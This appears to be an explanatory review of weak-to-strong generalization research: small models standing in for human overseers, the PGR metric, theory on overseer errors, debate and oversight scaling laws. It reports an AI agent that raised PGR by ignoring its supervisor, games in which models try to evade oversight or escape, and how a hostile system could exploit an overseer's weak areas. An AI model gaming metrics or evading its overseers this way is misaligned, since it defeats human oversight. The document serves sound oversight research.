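# Small Models as Stand-ins for Human Overseers of Stronger AI

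## What the small model stands in for

Developers use human judgment to steer AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether that code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so training on the reviewer's ratings would reward code that merely looks right.

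Researchers have responded in two ways. One is scalable oversight, which improves the person's judgment, usually with AI help, so that they can judge work they could not judge unaided. The other is to accept the person's weak judgments and try to make the model generalize well from them. Ansh described this division in a LessWrong post and argued that researchers should treat the two as a single direction and mix them freely. Experiments on either approach are awkward to arrange because they need a system more capable than its overseer, yet the researcher must know the right answers to score the results.

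Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. The small model is the weak supervisor, and the large model that learns from its labels is the strong student. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student ends up better than its supervisor.

### The three steps and the score

The procedure needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

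1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, meaning that they give a model which has already learned from a large body of text some further training on this one task. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples. Its mistakes stay in.
2. They fine-tune a much larger model on the small model's labels. The larger model gets no true labels for the task.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model could do on the task if its teacher made no mistakes.

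It isn't obvious that step 2 should yield anything better than the small model, because the large model is trained to reproduce the small model's labels, errors included. The hope is that the large model can draw on what it has already learned. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code follows its instructions, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the concept to apply. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on 22 text classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the preference comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models.

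Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student closes 15 of them, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

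PGR is a ratio, and it can mislead anyone who reads it as a level of accuracy. The same 15-point gain under a ceiling of 95% would give a PGR of only 0.43. If a supervisor scores 78% and its student reaches the 80% ceiling, PGR is a perfect 1, though the gain is only two points. PGR also doesn't measure whether the supervisor contributed to the gain, and a gain made without the supervisor's help is not evidence about any kind of supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on raising PGR. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entry, but a less blatant version would be hard to spot.

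Researchers now routinely use a weak model in place of a human supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) says the weak model "simulates human supervision", and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work by Wen and colleagues, says the weak model "stands in for humans". In that work, the teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Wen and colleagues chose the pair because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. These reasons are sensible, but none of them concerns how closely the teacher resembles a person.

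Results from that pair also transferred poorly. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five days. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, and they had tried only one method. Still, if a technique can fail to transfer between pairs of models, a forecast about people needs more support than a high PGR between two models.

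### Where a person differs from the stand-in

A person differs from the small model in what they do well and badly, how freely they can act, and how much information the strong model already has about their habits. These differences don't all bias a forecast in the same direction.

The small model differs from a human overseer in its abilities. The models that Burns and colleagues used shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the supervisor was close to a smaller version of the student. Such a supervisor is probably weaker than the student on every kind of item, or nearly so, whereas people are well behind AI systems on some tasks and ahead on others. This difference affects opportunity, the share of items on which the overseer is right and the AI is wrong. A uniformly weaker supervisor offers little opportunity, so the most anyone can hope for is to draw out what the strong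 model already knows, and the ceiling is set on that basis. A person who knows things that the strong model doesn't could in principle raise it past that ceiling. PGR couldn't measure this, because its denominator turns negative if the supervisor beats the ceiling on some class of items. In this respect, small-model experiments probably understate what human overseers can do, provided the student learns from the person's corrections without also learning their mistakes.

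Human overseers' greater freedom to act has the same effect. The small model in the three-step procedure is a passive labeler. It gives one judgment per item and cannot run the code, look something up, change its mind or ask the student to explain itself. A human who does these things is an active overseer. In a simple version that Ansh described, a human rater compares two answers, asks the model to criticize both, picks one and says how confident they are. The reward model then trains only on the confident choices. The critiques should improve the rater's labels, and the confidence filter should remove the unreliable ones.

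The original supervisor was passive partly because of the models available at the time. As Ansh pointed out, generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between the models is large, but getting a large gap then meant using a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, which was far too weak to take part in any back-and-forth. Later small models can hold a conversation, and some of the experiments below use them as judges that ask questions. Experiments with a passive supervisor therefore probably understate what people can do, though this is less certain than it might seem, because a system that answers an overseer's questions also has more chances to mislead them.

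The remaining difference could instead make the experiments overstate what human labels would achieve, because a strong model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Large models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and are likely to be very good at predicting what people will think and say. Suppose that human raters tend to mark long, assured answers as correct. A strong student trained on their ratings could learn which answers are correct and treat the raters' mistakes as noise, or it could learn which answers people would call correct. The second rule fits the ratings better because it reproduces the mistakes, and the student's earlier training on human writing makes that rule easier to learn. A student supervised by a small model has had no comparable training on that model's errors, and Burns and colleagues found that their larger students copied the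 supervisor's errors less than smaller students did.

### The differences that Burns and colleagues named

This last difference is one of two that Burns and colleagues themselves singled out. They called it imitation saliency, meaning how easily a strong model can learn to reproduce its supervisor's judgments, including the errors. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), gives this difference as its only example.

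The other problem, which they called pretraining leakage, concerns the task more than the supervisor. GPT-4's pretraining text very probably included simple science questions like those in the test sets, along with good human answers. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out an ability the model had already seen in human examples. There would be no such examples of a future system's superhuman abilities. Those abilities might come from reinforcement learning, for instance, and be more latent in the model, which would make them harder to bring out with poor labels. Like imitation saliency, pretraining leakage would make today's results too optimistic.

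Burns and colleagues ran one check for leakage, in computer vision. They had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label photographs for DINO models, which learn from images without being shown category names. The student still recovered about half the gap. This is somewhat reassuring because the student's knowledge really was latent, but it was knowledge of what is in a photograph, which people can check at a glance.

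Both of the named differences would make the small-model results look better than the real case. The list omits two differences that would have the opposite effect, the jagged profile and the freedom to act, so the experiments can't be assumed to set an upper bound on what human supervision can do. Burns and colleagues did remark that human errors may be of a different type from small-model errors, and they treated interaction between supervisor and student as a complementary line of research. Both choices are reasonable for a paper about generalization, but they leave the direction of the overall bias unsettled. They openly presented the set-up as removing one major mismatch in earlier work, with others still to fix.

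They also proposed testing how much the mismatches matter by having third-grade children, aged eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models and checking whether the results look qualitatively similar to those from small-model supervisors. This would be useful because a child is a real human supervisor who is far behind the model on most academic tasks, and adults can still score the outcome. The pretraining text also contains plenty of evidence about how children reason and make mistakes, so the student could imitate them, as the worry about imitation saliency assumes. The proposal would do less to address the other differences. Adult answers to the test questions would still be in the pretraining data, so leakage would remain. Children who only supply labels are also as passive as any small model, so the comparison would show how human errors affect a student but not what a person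 could achieve by asking questions.

### Lacking information and lacking skill

Experiments on oversight have used two kinds of weak supervisor. One has an information gap and would get the answer right if shown what the stronger party sees. The other has a skill gap and can't work out the answer even after seeing everything. The small model in the three-step procedure has a skill gap, since it reads the same items as the student.

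Many experiments with human judges create an information gap instead, because it is easy to build and measure. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The design is a variant of sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts can get expert-level results from a model that is better than they are but worse than experts. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short verified quotations. The judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered the judges' score, because in an unlimited debate the debaters could have closed the gap by revealing the entire story. More quotations would not close a gap in ability, where the judge can't follow the argument.

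Debate seems to help a judge who lacks information more than one who lacks ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates across nine tasks, with language models as debaters and judges. On the tasks where only the debaters could see the source article, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, though no better than when they read the article themselves. On tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where weaker judges lacked only ability, debate brought a small advantage or none. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points to a flaw in the comparison that may explain part of this. When the article is hidden, a judge who answers alone has less information than one who hears a debate, so some of debate's apparent benefit comes from the facts the debaters pass on. This is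 hard to correct for even when nothing is hidden.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore gave their debaters no private text. Instead, they had a stronger model argue before weaker models and people without expertise in the subject. They used benchmark rankings to show that the debater was stronger than the model judges, but conceded that these rankings are a limited measure of the gap. The human and model judges may also have been weak in different ways. The questions concerned little-known developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Someone who has never heard of mirror life mostly lacks facts, whereas a model judge may have the facts but reason badly with them.

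Human overseers of advanced AI will often face both gaps at once. A programmer reviewing that million lines of code can access every line but doesn't have time to read them all, and may not understand some of them even with unlimited time. A shortage of time has much the same effect as an information gap. For example, Michael and colleagues used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone in the untimed group got right. Tools, helpers and the chance to ask questions should help an overseer who lacks time or information more than one who has read everything and still can't tell which answer is right. The small model was built to represent the second kind of overseer.

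## Theory: why it matters which errors an overseer makes

How much an overseer can add to an AI depends on more than how often the overseer is right. Two people may each answer 70% of questions correctly, yet only one of them may be of any use in checking a system that answers 85% correctly. The useful one is right about some of the questions that the system gets wrong. Every question falls into one of four groups:

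| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer right** | both right | opportunity |
| **Overseer wrong** | risk | both wrong |

Risk, the counterpart of opportunity, is the share of questions that the overseer gets wrong and the AI gets right, where overruling the AI would do harm. The AI's accuracy is the "both right" share plus the risk, and the overseer's accuracy is the "both right" share plus the opportunity.

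An oracle router is an imaginary selector that picks the correct answer whenever either party has it. It fails only when both are wrong. The better party working alone already collects the larger of the two off-diagonal groups, so the router adds the smaller one:

$$\text{gain over the better party} = \min(\text{opportunity}, \text{risk})$$

When the AI is more accurate overall than the overseer, risk is larger than opportunity, and combining their judgments can improve accuracy by at most the opportunity.

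Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and an overseer is right 70% of the time. These figures don't determine how much their errors overlap, and the router's accuracy depends on that overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Opportunity | Risk | Both wrong | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer is right only where the AI is right | 70% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Errors are independent | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
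| They are never wrong together | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

If the overseer is right only where the AI is right, the overseer is uniformly weaker and the ceiling stays at 85%. If their errors are independent, the overseer is right on 70% of the 15% of questions that the AI gets wrong, which gives an opportunity of 10.5% and a ceiling of 95.5%. Independence is probably too optimistic an assumption for most real pairs, since some questions are hard for everyone. Correlated errors reduce the opportunity. If both fail on 9% of questions instead of 4.5%, the opportunity falls to 6% and the ceiling to 91%.

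### Knowing when to side with the overseer

Actual accuracy can fall well below the 95.5% ceiling. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, so the overseer and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 36% of questions, and the AI is right in about 71% of those disagreements. Always siding with the overseer would give 70% accuracy, settling disagreements by coin toss would give 77.5%, and always siding with the AI would give 85%. With no further information, the best policy is therefore to ignore the overseer.

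A real selector needs some sign of who is right in each disagreement. One that sides with the overseer in 80% of the disagreements where the overseer is right, and in 20% of those where the AI is right, gains 8.4 points and loses 5.1, for a total of 88.3%. This is complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI together judge better than either does alone. A selector with rates of 60% and 30% would gain 6.3 points and lose 7.65, and the pair would do worse than the AI by itself. To break even, the selector has to be about 2.4 times as likely to side with the overseer when the overseer is right as when the overseer is wrong.

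The requirement gets stricter as the AI improves. If the AI reaches 95% accuracy while the overseer stays at 70%, with independent errors, the share of cases where the overseer is right and the AI is wrong falls to 3.5%, and the AI is right in 89% of disagreements. The selector then has to be about eight times as likely to side with the overseer when the overseer is right as when the overseer is wrong. An active overseer can gather evidence about which answer is right, whereas a passive labeler supplies little more than an answer.

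When developers train a strong student on the overseer's labels, there is no separate selector. Training itself has to teach the student what the overseer got right without also teaching it the overseer's mistakes. Several groups have worked out conditions under which it does.

### The disagreement theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, where each label is a number, such as the score of an essay. They measured the distance between two sets of scores as the average squared difference. The student's misfit is the distance that remains between its scores and the supervisor's after training. They proved that

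$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which it failed to copy it.

The proof is geometric, with each possible way of scoring the essays treated as a point in space. The rules that the student can learn must form a convex region, meaning that any blend of two rules in the region is also in it. The correct rule must lie in this region, but the supervisor's rule need not. Training takes the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor's rule. From there, the directions to the supervisor's rule and to the correct rule are at least a right angle apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between those two rules is then at least the sum of their squared distances from the student.

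For example, suppose the region is a flat floor containing the truth, and the supervisor's rule sits 3 units along the floor from the truth and 4 units above it. The supervisor's error is 3² + 4² = 25. The closest point on the floor is directly below the supervisor's rule, so the misfit is 4² = 16 and the student's error is 3² = 9. The student still makes all of the horizontal part of the supervisor's mistake, but not the vertical part, which it cannot represent.

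The theorem applies to any supervisor, including a human, but the gain depends on how much of the supervisor's error the strong model cannot easily represent. If the model can easily represent all of a human's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Charikar and colleagues pointed out that in their setting any misfit is movement toward the truth, whether it comes from random or systematic mistakes. They expected that the kind of mistake could matter in classification, where the label is a category.

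The assumption that the student can represent the truth is also less safe for people than for small models. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks so that the more capable one did the labeling, and the misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. A person with uneven abilities may likewise know things about some topics that the student cannot represent. On those topics, the misfit measures what the student failed to learn.

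The convexity assumption holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but it generally fails when they train the whole network. In small simulations with non-convex sets of rules, the gain still tracked the misfit, so this assumption may be the least worrying of the three.

Most oversight decisions sort things into categories, such as safe or unsafe, and the guarantee is harder to get for these decisions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a version for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, but it requires an unusual form of training. Ordinary training penalizes the student for giving a low probability to an answer that the supervisor rates as likely, while their version penalizes it for giving a high probability to an answer that the supervisor rates as unlikely.

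With ordinary training, the student's disagreement with its supervisor no longer measures how much the student has improved. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training also works to reduce the disagreement, so the longer it continues, the less room the student has to improve on its supervisor.

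### Mistakes that the student cannot fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) examines where a supervisor's mistakes fall among its correct labels. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The rule mislabels a favorable review that praises a horror film's "horrible" monster.

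A student that only counts words can learn this rule perfectly, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on the two words, but it then does no better than the rule. A student that uses the meaning of the text represents the horror review as similar to other favorable reviews, many of which the rule labeled correctly. To copy the mistake, this student would also have to get some of those similar reviews wrong, which would make it fit the labels worse overall.

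The formal version needs two conditions. The student must be robust, which means that it gives similar items (here, paraphrases of a review) the same answer. The data must also show expansion, which means that the neighborhoods of correctly labeled items reach many of the mislabeled ones. Write $\alpha$ for the supervisor's error rate on items of a given true class and $c$ for the strength of the expansion. For a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well,

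$$\text{student's error} \le \text{student's disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

and there is a further penalty if the student is not robust everywhere. Suppose that the labels are wrong 20% of the time and the student disagrees with them 20% of the time. If $c$ is 0.8, the student's error is at most 16%, which beats the supervisor. If $c$ is 0.4, the bound is 28% and guarantees nothing of use.

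Lang and colleagues checked this on real film reviews, with a student built on a pretrained sentence model. Among negative reviews, the rule had mislabeled 11% of those it covered, and the student got at most 4% wrong across five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule had mislabeled 33%, and the student got as many as 35% wrong. The estimated expansion was about 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted which class the student would improve on. However, the result comes from a single small task, and the estimate of the expansion is heuristic.

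The rule's mistakes were entirely systematic, so a student can improve on a supervisor whose errors aren't random. Whether it does depends on how the student groups items. Two human raters might each mislabel 20% of correct answers. One makes occasional mistakes when tired, so each mislabeled answer sits among similar answers with correct labels. The other marks down any answer that admits uncertainty. Rewording a hedged answer usually leaves it hedged, so similar answers get the same wrong label. A student that recognizes hedging can copy the second rater exactly without making more errors on other answers, and will inherit the full 20% error.

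Burns and colleagues feared that a strong model could copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. If they are right, the unfittable-errors condition holds better for small models than for people, and an experiment with a small supervisor will overstate what passive labeling by people could achieve. The theorem also requires the supervisor to be right more often than wrong within each class. People probably meet that condition on most material, but perhaps not on false answers written to persuade them.

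### The Bayesian objection

A strong enough student could still learn to fit any mistakes the supervisor makes. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief toward whichever one best predicts the data, which here are the supervisor's labels. If one hypothesis is "the label is whatever this supervisor would say", the learner will eventually favor it over "the label is the truth, with some errors", because it predicts the errors as well.

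This can happen quickly. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong. The truth hypothesis treats the errors as noise, giving each correct label a probability of 80% and each wrong one 20%, while the imitation hypothesis predicts every label with certainty. On average, each label then favors imitation by about 0.72 bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Even if the student began with odds of a million to one against imitation, about 28 labels would make the two hypotheses equally likely. If the student could predict only 90% of the supervisor's labels, it would take about 80. Ordinary training sets are far larger than either number.

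One reply is that a strong student may have no accurate model of its weak supervisor. Being better at the task doesn't tell it which errors the smaller model makes, and it might need to be much stronger before it could reproduce them. This reply gets weaker as the gap in ability grows, and oversight researchers care most about large gaps. It is also weaker for human supervisors, because a strong model can probably predict their errors better than a small model's. In the arithmetic above, a low starting belief in imitation delays imitation by only a few dozen labels, so unpredictable errors are the more lasting protection.

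Another reply is that developers don't train networks to the point that the Bayesian argument assumes. They make a few passes over the labels, and can stop early or limit the labels' total influence. These measures slow imitation, but they also limit how much the student can learn from an overseer who is right. Developers would like the labels to have a strong influence on items in the opportunity group and a weak one on those in the risk group, but they can't tell in advance which items belong to which group.

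Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reached a pessimistic result without assuming a perfect imitator. They modeled a pretrained system as a mixture of hidden concepts, in which alignment changes how often each concept is used. The system's own data are biased because the mixture is wrong, and the weak labels are biased because the supervisor is imperfect. In general, no blend of the two converges on the right answer, even with unlimited data. Having the strong model rewrite the weak labels first also leaves an error. They found an idealized procedure that does converge, but they don't regard it as practical.

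This is consistent with the disagreement theorem, because a student can beat its supervisor and still permanently keep a share of the supervisor's mistakes. In the example with the flat floor, the student cut the error from 25 to 9, but more labels from the same supervisor would never reduce it further. For forecasting human oversight, the size and content of that remaining share matter at least as much as the improvement, since a blind spot shared by all the human labelers would remain however many of them labeled the data.

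### One capability score or several

The training results take the supervisor's errors on a single task as given. Forecasts about stronger systems also need to describe how overseers and AI compare across tasks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) derived this comparison from one number, a model's general capability. They called the overseer the Guard and the system trying to defeat oversight the Houdini, and had language models play both roles in four games.

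They scored players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. A model's rating in each game depends on its general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. The game rating is flat below some minimum general rating, then rises linearly, and levels off once further general capability brings no benefit.

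They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points ahead, allowing for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guessed would get 50%. It was 13.5% for Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code, and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI trying to escape.

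The lines differ between games and between the two roles, so a Guard with a lower general rating isn't always expected to lose. In the backdoor game, even the strongest Houdinis barely got past a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Within one role in one game, though, performance depends only on the general rating, so a lower-rated player can never be better than a higher-rated one at some part of the job. That may be a fair approximation for language models, which developers build in similar ways from similar data. Engels and colleagues didn't put any people on the scale, and a player with uneven skills has no natural place on it.

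When skill has a second dimension, a forecast based on a single score can be too pessimistic about the overseer. Suppose that three quarters of contests depend on a skill where the AI leads by 600 points, and the rest on a skill where the overseer leads by 200. The AI's average lead is still 400 points, which would give the overseer 9% of contests. But the overseer wins about 3% of the first group and 76% of the second, or 21% overall.

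The same holds for the pair with accuracies of 85% and 70%. Suppose 80% of the questions are of one kind, on which the AI scores 95% and the overseer 67.5%, and the other 20% are of a second kind, on which the AI scores 45% and the overseer 80%. Their overall accuracies are unchanged. If errors are independent within each kind, the opportunity is 11.5%, close to the earlier 10.5%. But now following the AI on the first kind and the overseer on the second gives 92% accuracy, even without any way of telling who is right on a particular question. When the overseer is less accurate than the AI on every kind of question, no such rule exists, and most of the opportunity may stay out of reach.

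This advantage depends on who chooses the questions. A hostile system that knew the overseer's profile would pick contests where it leads by 600 points, and would lose only about 3% of them. Jaggedness helps an overseer who checks ordinary work or can steer the contest toward familiar topics, but it can hurt one whose opponent is free to look for the overseer's weakest area. Against such an opponent, the single-score forecast of 9% would be too optimistic.

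### What a debate could add

In all of the training results, the overseer only labels. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked what the same limited overseer could decide by judging a debate between two AI systems. They answered using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the judge as a polynomial-time procedure, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

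A judge who answers alone can decide the problems in the class P. A judge who checks an answer that someone else supplies can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A judge who hears a debate of up to polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE. That class covers everything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though no one has proved it.

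The extra power comes from breaking a large claim into pieces. Suppose one debater states the total of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The opponent disputes the total, so the first debater must state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total was false, at least one of the new totals must be false too, and the opponent picks that half to dispute. They keep halving the list, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge looks up. An honest debater can give true totals throughout, so only a debater whose first total was false is forced to defend a false number at the end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) generalizes this result, showing that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's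 size.

Debate in this sense is another reason to think that experiments with passive labelers understate what an active overseer could do. A small model that hears a debate has an advantage over one that only labels. The argument doesn't favor people over small models, since either could be the judge.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally. In the example, the opponent must know which half of the list is wrong. If neither debater can work that out, the judge may accept a false total. Optimal debaters might need unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes this requirement. In a debate protocol that meets the paper's conditions, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. Honesty is then a winning strategy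 that a real system could compute, though training might still fail to find it.

The proof also relies on the judge getting the last small step right. A person who makes occasional random mistakes could repeat the check to catch them, but someone who consistently misjudges a certain kind of step is easier to mislead. A skilled debater with the wrong answer would try to steer the argument to a step of that kind.

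## Measured ability profiles: small against large models, people against AI

In theory, an overseer that is uniformly weaker than an AI can add little to what the AI already knows. Researchers usually assume that a small model is uniformly weaker than a large one, but they can check this by giving both the same questions and counting the ones that only the small model gets right.

Luck inflates that count. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared sizes of BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, BERT-Base was right and the larger BERT-Large wrong on 4.5% of items, while the reverse was true on 7%. Two copies of BERT-Large that differed only in the random seed of their final training gave different answers on 8.6% of items, so each copy was right where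 the other was wrong on up to about 4.3%. The 4.5% opportunity from the smaller model was therefore hardly more than a second copy of BERT-Large would have offered.

To separate real advantages from luck, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times, then used the 50 runs per size to estimate how often each size gets a given item right. Small models would still appear to beat large ones on some items by chance, so the researchers also made two control groups, each half small models and half large, that could differ only by luck. For any chosen margin, they took the share of items on which the large models trailed the small ones by that margin and subtracted the share on which one control group trailed the other by the same margin. The result is a lower bound on the share of items on which the small models are really better.

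BERT-Large models trailed BERT-Mini, the smallest model, by at least 40 points on 4.2% of items, against 0.35% in the control. Subtracting the control rate leaves about 4% of items on which BERT-Mini was really better, on a task where BERT-Large's overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Across three tasks, BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Mini on at least 1–4% of items, while its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher.

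Some of these reversals come from errors in the answer key. One of the researchers rechecked the labels without knowing which items were reversals. On the sentence task, he judged 66% of the labels on reversed items to be correct, compared with 86% on other items. Most of the remaining labels on reversed items were debatable rather than plainly wrong. After allowing for bad labels, Zhong and colleagues still found more reversals than chance would produce, but could see no pattern in them. This limits the reversals' value for oversight, since nobody can write a rule for when to trust the small model without being able to describe what it is better at.

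### One general ability, or nearly one

BERT-Large is tiny by current standards, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For later models, most of the evidence is about scores on whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number per model can account for most of the differences in scores. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people's test results in 1904 and called the number *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores.

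The corresponding figure for language models is higher. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five.

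Item response theory, a method from educational testing, applies the same idea to single questions. In a standard version that Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, describe, a model with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}}$$

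where $\alpha$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the model with the higher $\theta$ has a better chance on every question. The other model is then uniformly weaker in terms of probability, though it will still sometimes be the only one to get a question right. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, the difficulty is 0, the small model's ability is 0 and the large model's is 1.5. The small model is right 50% of the time and the large one 82%. If their luck is independent, only the small model is right in 9% of attempts. A selector that knows only the two abilities and the question can't make use of that 9%, because the large model is always the better bet.

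A single ability is a good approximation, but not a perfect one. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 AI models to 109,564 questions and fitted a statistical model with several abilities, one of which counts toward every question. Given a new AI model's answers to only 16 questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than seven points, and did better than a version with one ability.

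Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* presents this disagreement as a sign that the studies don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover the full range of relevant abilities. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. These factors overlap. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second seems to pick out models that are good at multi-step work with tools but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

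Even with a strong general factor, models can rank differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models picked at random would swap order between two such benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Many of these swaps would be between models of similar ability, though, whereas weak-to-strong experiments pair models whose abilities are far apart.

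The general factor may also partly reflect when models were released. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which would produce high correlations between benchmarks even if each generation had its own specialists. When he grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained just four models, so the drop may not be real. If it is, models trained specifically to reason have begun to differ in more than overall ability.

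A model's size is also a poor guide to its general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Anyone choosing a weak supervisor should therefore go by measured ability and not just parameter count.

### Where larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence containing a typo. Small models usually copied it correctly, while larger models more often corrected the typo. Another redefined a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and asked a question that depended on the new meaning.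 McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the instructions in the prompt. Paid annotators agreed with the intended answers on 98–100% of the items they checked, so people found these tasks easy.

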